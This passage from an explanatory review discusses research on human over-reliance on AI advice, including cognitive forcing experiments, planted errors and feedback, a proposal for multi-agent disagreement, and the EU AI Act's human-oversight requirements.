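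The order in which people read information can influence them even when they aren't asked to commit to an answer. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this with AI summaries and user reviews. The summary affected people's ratings more when they read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. A website could therefore reduce the influence of its AI summary by placing it below the reviews, though the experiment does not show that people would then make better choices.

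### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes the user think before accepting the AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. One such step is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this step with two others and introduced cognitive forcing to much of the later research on AI advice.

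The researchers analysed answers from 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggestions by showing how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste.

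Some designs showed participants the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others required one of three forcing steps: clicking a button to see the suggestion, giving their own answer first, or waiting 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the picture. Each participant tried two of the designs. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

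| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can estimate how often people were right when it was right:

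advice shown at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 72 per cent

forcing step: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 67 per cent

By this rough estimate, the forcing steps lowered people's scores by about five points on the questions where the AI could have helped them. These questions were three times as common as those with wrong advice, so the small loss on each cancelled most of the larger gain on the wrong-advice questions.

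None of the three forcing steps was significantly better than the others. The button is probably the weakest in principle, because people can click it without thinking. Shaw and Nave's assistant also answered only when participants asked, and most who asked followed its answer even when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the forcing steps most helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence comes from the full task, in which people had to find both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people with a high need for cognition, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, a rise that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 per cent and from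 9 to 26 per cent respectively. The unequal benefit may therefore be limited to harder problems.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed advice at once. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on how much they would like to use the system, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that picked the design users said they preferred might therefore leave them more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

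### Questions about an AI's plan

Buçinca's participants checked one suggestion at a time, but someone who asks a chatbot for a report may have to judge a plan and several hundred words of text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps for this kind of work. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the corresponding draft repeated it.

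Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. They then went through one of four conditions before rating it again and writing feedback:

- **Assumptions** (45 people): choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in including it.
- **What-if** (50 people): choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both** (59 people): answer the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
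- **Control** (60 people): click a button to continue.

The researchers counted it as over-reliance when someone's feedback accepted work that contained a planted error. Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question. Only that difference was statistically significant, and no forcing step differed significantly from the control. The results therefore show only that the assumptions question did better than another forcing step, although the abstract describes it as the most effective at reducing over-reliance.

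The result is harder to interpret because the study's statistical model, which allows for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw figures in two ways. In the model, people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, even though their raw accuracy was the highest of the four groups. The model also shows more accurate feedback on work that contained errors, while the raw figures show the opposite. Both contradictions would make sense if the model had been predicting inaccurate feedback by mistake. The model would then favour the assumptions question over the control, but as published the study does not establish that any of the forcing steps worked.

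Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues found that the questions led some of them to look at parts of the plan they had skipped and return to the source material. This may be useful even if it did not lead them to the error.

### A proposal for built-in disagreement

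In March 2026, Xu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that friction be a permanent feature of AI systems. They argue that smooth, confident answers encourage people to stop thinking. Instead of one answer, they would show users a structured disagreement between several AI agents, one of them acting as a "devil's advocate", and let the user decide between them. They would require this in areas such as medicine and the courts, and forbid it for trivial searches and for emergencies with no time for debate.

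No one has tested the proposal directly. Xu and colleagues analysed 1,223 research papers and found that most focused on making AI easier to use, but this describes what researchers study, not how users behave. They offer three hypotheses for others to test. The first is that a devil's advocate reduces surrender more than agents that agree with one another. The second is that some friction helps, but too much overwhelms people and they surrender anyway. The third is that disagreement does more than ordinary explanations to stop people overrating how well they understand a problem.

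Related experiments give some reason for doubt. Seeing an argument for the AI's second choice did not make Bansal's participants significantly more accurate. When one agent repeated their mistake and another was right, Gor's trivia teams usually sided with the first. A devil's advocate who argues against a correct answer could talk people out of it. Tests of the proposal would need to show that people choose the better argument, not only that they think harder.

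### Feedback, accountability and planted errors

People can learn which advice to trust only if they find out how their decisions turned out. Feedback helped Jones's participants learn this, and feedback combined with pay helped Shaw and Nave's. The trivia teams also had immediate feedback. In the rounds where they could discuss the AI's suggestions, their share of wrong answers fell from 28 to 18 per cent as they gained practice. The rounds had different themes, so some of that improvement may reflect easier questions.

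Most offices could not match this. A housing officer who wrongly turns down an applicant may never hear about it. The office could have a second person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice, and discuss the disagreements with staff. That would give officers some feedback. It would also show how accurate people are without advice, which the office needs to know to decide which cases should get it.

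Another option is to make people answerable for their decisions. This helped students but had no significant effect on Mosier's pilots in a similar task. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock may help explain these mixed results. They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain how they reached it to someone who cares about accuracy and whose own preference they don't know.

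Many workplaces do not meet those conditions. If officials have to justify changing an AI's rating but not confirming it, accountability encourages them to confirm it. If they will be in trouble only for releasing someone who reoffends, their safest course is to follow every warning. An organisation could avoid the first problem by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official agreed with the AI.

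Training seems to work better when people see the automated aid fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, but still less than they should have.

Planted errors apply the same idea to everyday work. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell baggage screeners whether they spotted the weapons. This is meant to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets, which Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated in 2005. In 2007 they reported that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again.

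However, they found that rarity mainly affects how willing people are to report a target, not how well they can see one. Practice that makes people more willing to report targets will also produce more false alarms. Planting errors in AI advice could similarly make people reject more of the correct advice. A manager who counts only the planted errors that staff catch would not notice this.

Planted errors give people more reason to check only if someone, such as a manager, records how many they catch. The plant operator in the earlier example lost time by checking when only one output in 100 was wrong. Adding four planted errors to every 100 outputs would make errors five times as common, but missing a planted error would create no repair work, so she would still lose time by checking. The planted errors would also have to be removed before they did harm, which is easy with a picture of a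 gun but harder with a false diagnosis in a patient's notes.

There is little direct evidence on whether planting errors in AI advice keeps people alert to modern AI's mistakes. Researchers often plant errors, as Ghosh's team did, but they do so to measure whether people notice them, not to test whether this makes people more careful.

### What the European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing, courts and medical devices. It requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it.

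They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person to act on. Article 26 of the Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require anyone to show that over-reliance has fallen, or prescribe any of the arrangements described above, such as answering first. A maker might try to meet the awareness requirement with a warning in the manual and a short training module. In a 2025 analysis, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticised the Act for placing this duty mainly on makers, since automation bias also depends on workload and other conditions that only the organisation using the system controls.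 They also asked whether the law should require awareness of the bias or regulate the bias itself.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control where this would be disproportionate. Skitka's student pilots did no better in pairs, but they shared the job of monitoring. Two people who each reach their own conclusion might do better, provided neither sees the other's answer first. But if both start from the software's candidate, they may make the same mistake.

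None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and policing, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

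Awareness alone seems to have a limited effect. The most direct test is Skitka's experiment with solo and paired student pilots, which also varied their prior training. Teaching the students about automation bias and the errors it causes made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events that the aid failed to announce. This makes sense because a wary person can question an instruction they receive but has nothing to react to when a warning is missing.

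In the first Pakistani trial, flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores despite their 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without solving the problem. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias in advance. That research did not involve AI advice, but the difficulty is similar, since a doctor may remember from a course that people over-rely on machines and still have no way to tell that a particular recommendation is wrong.
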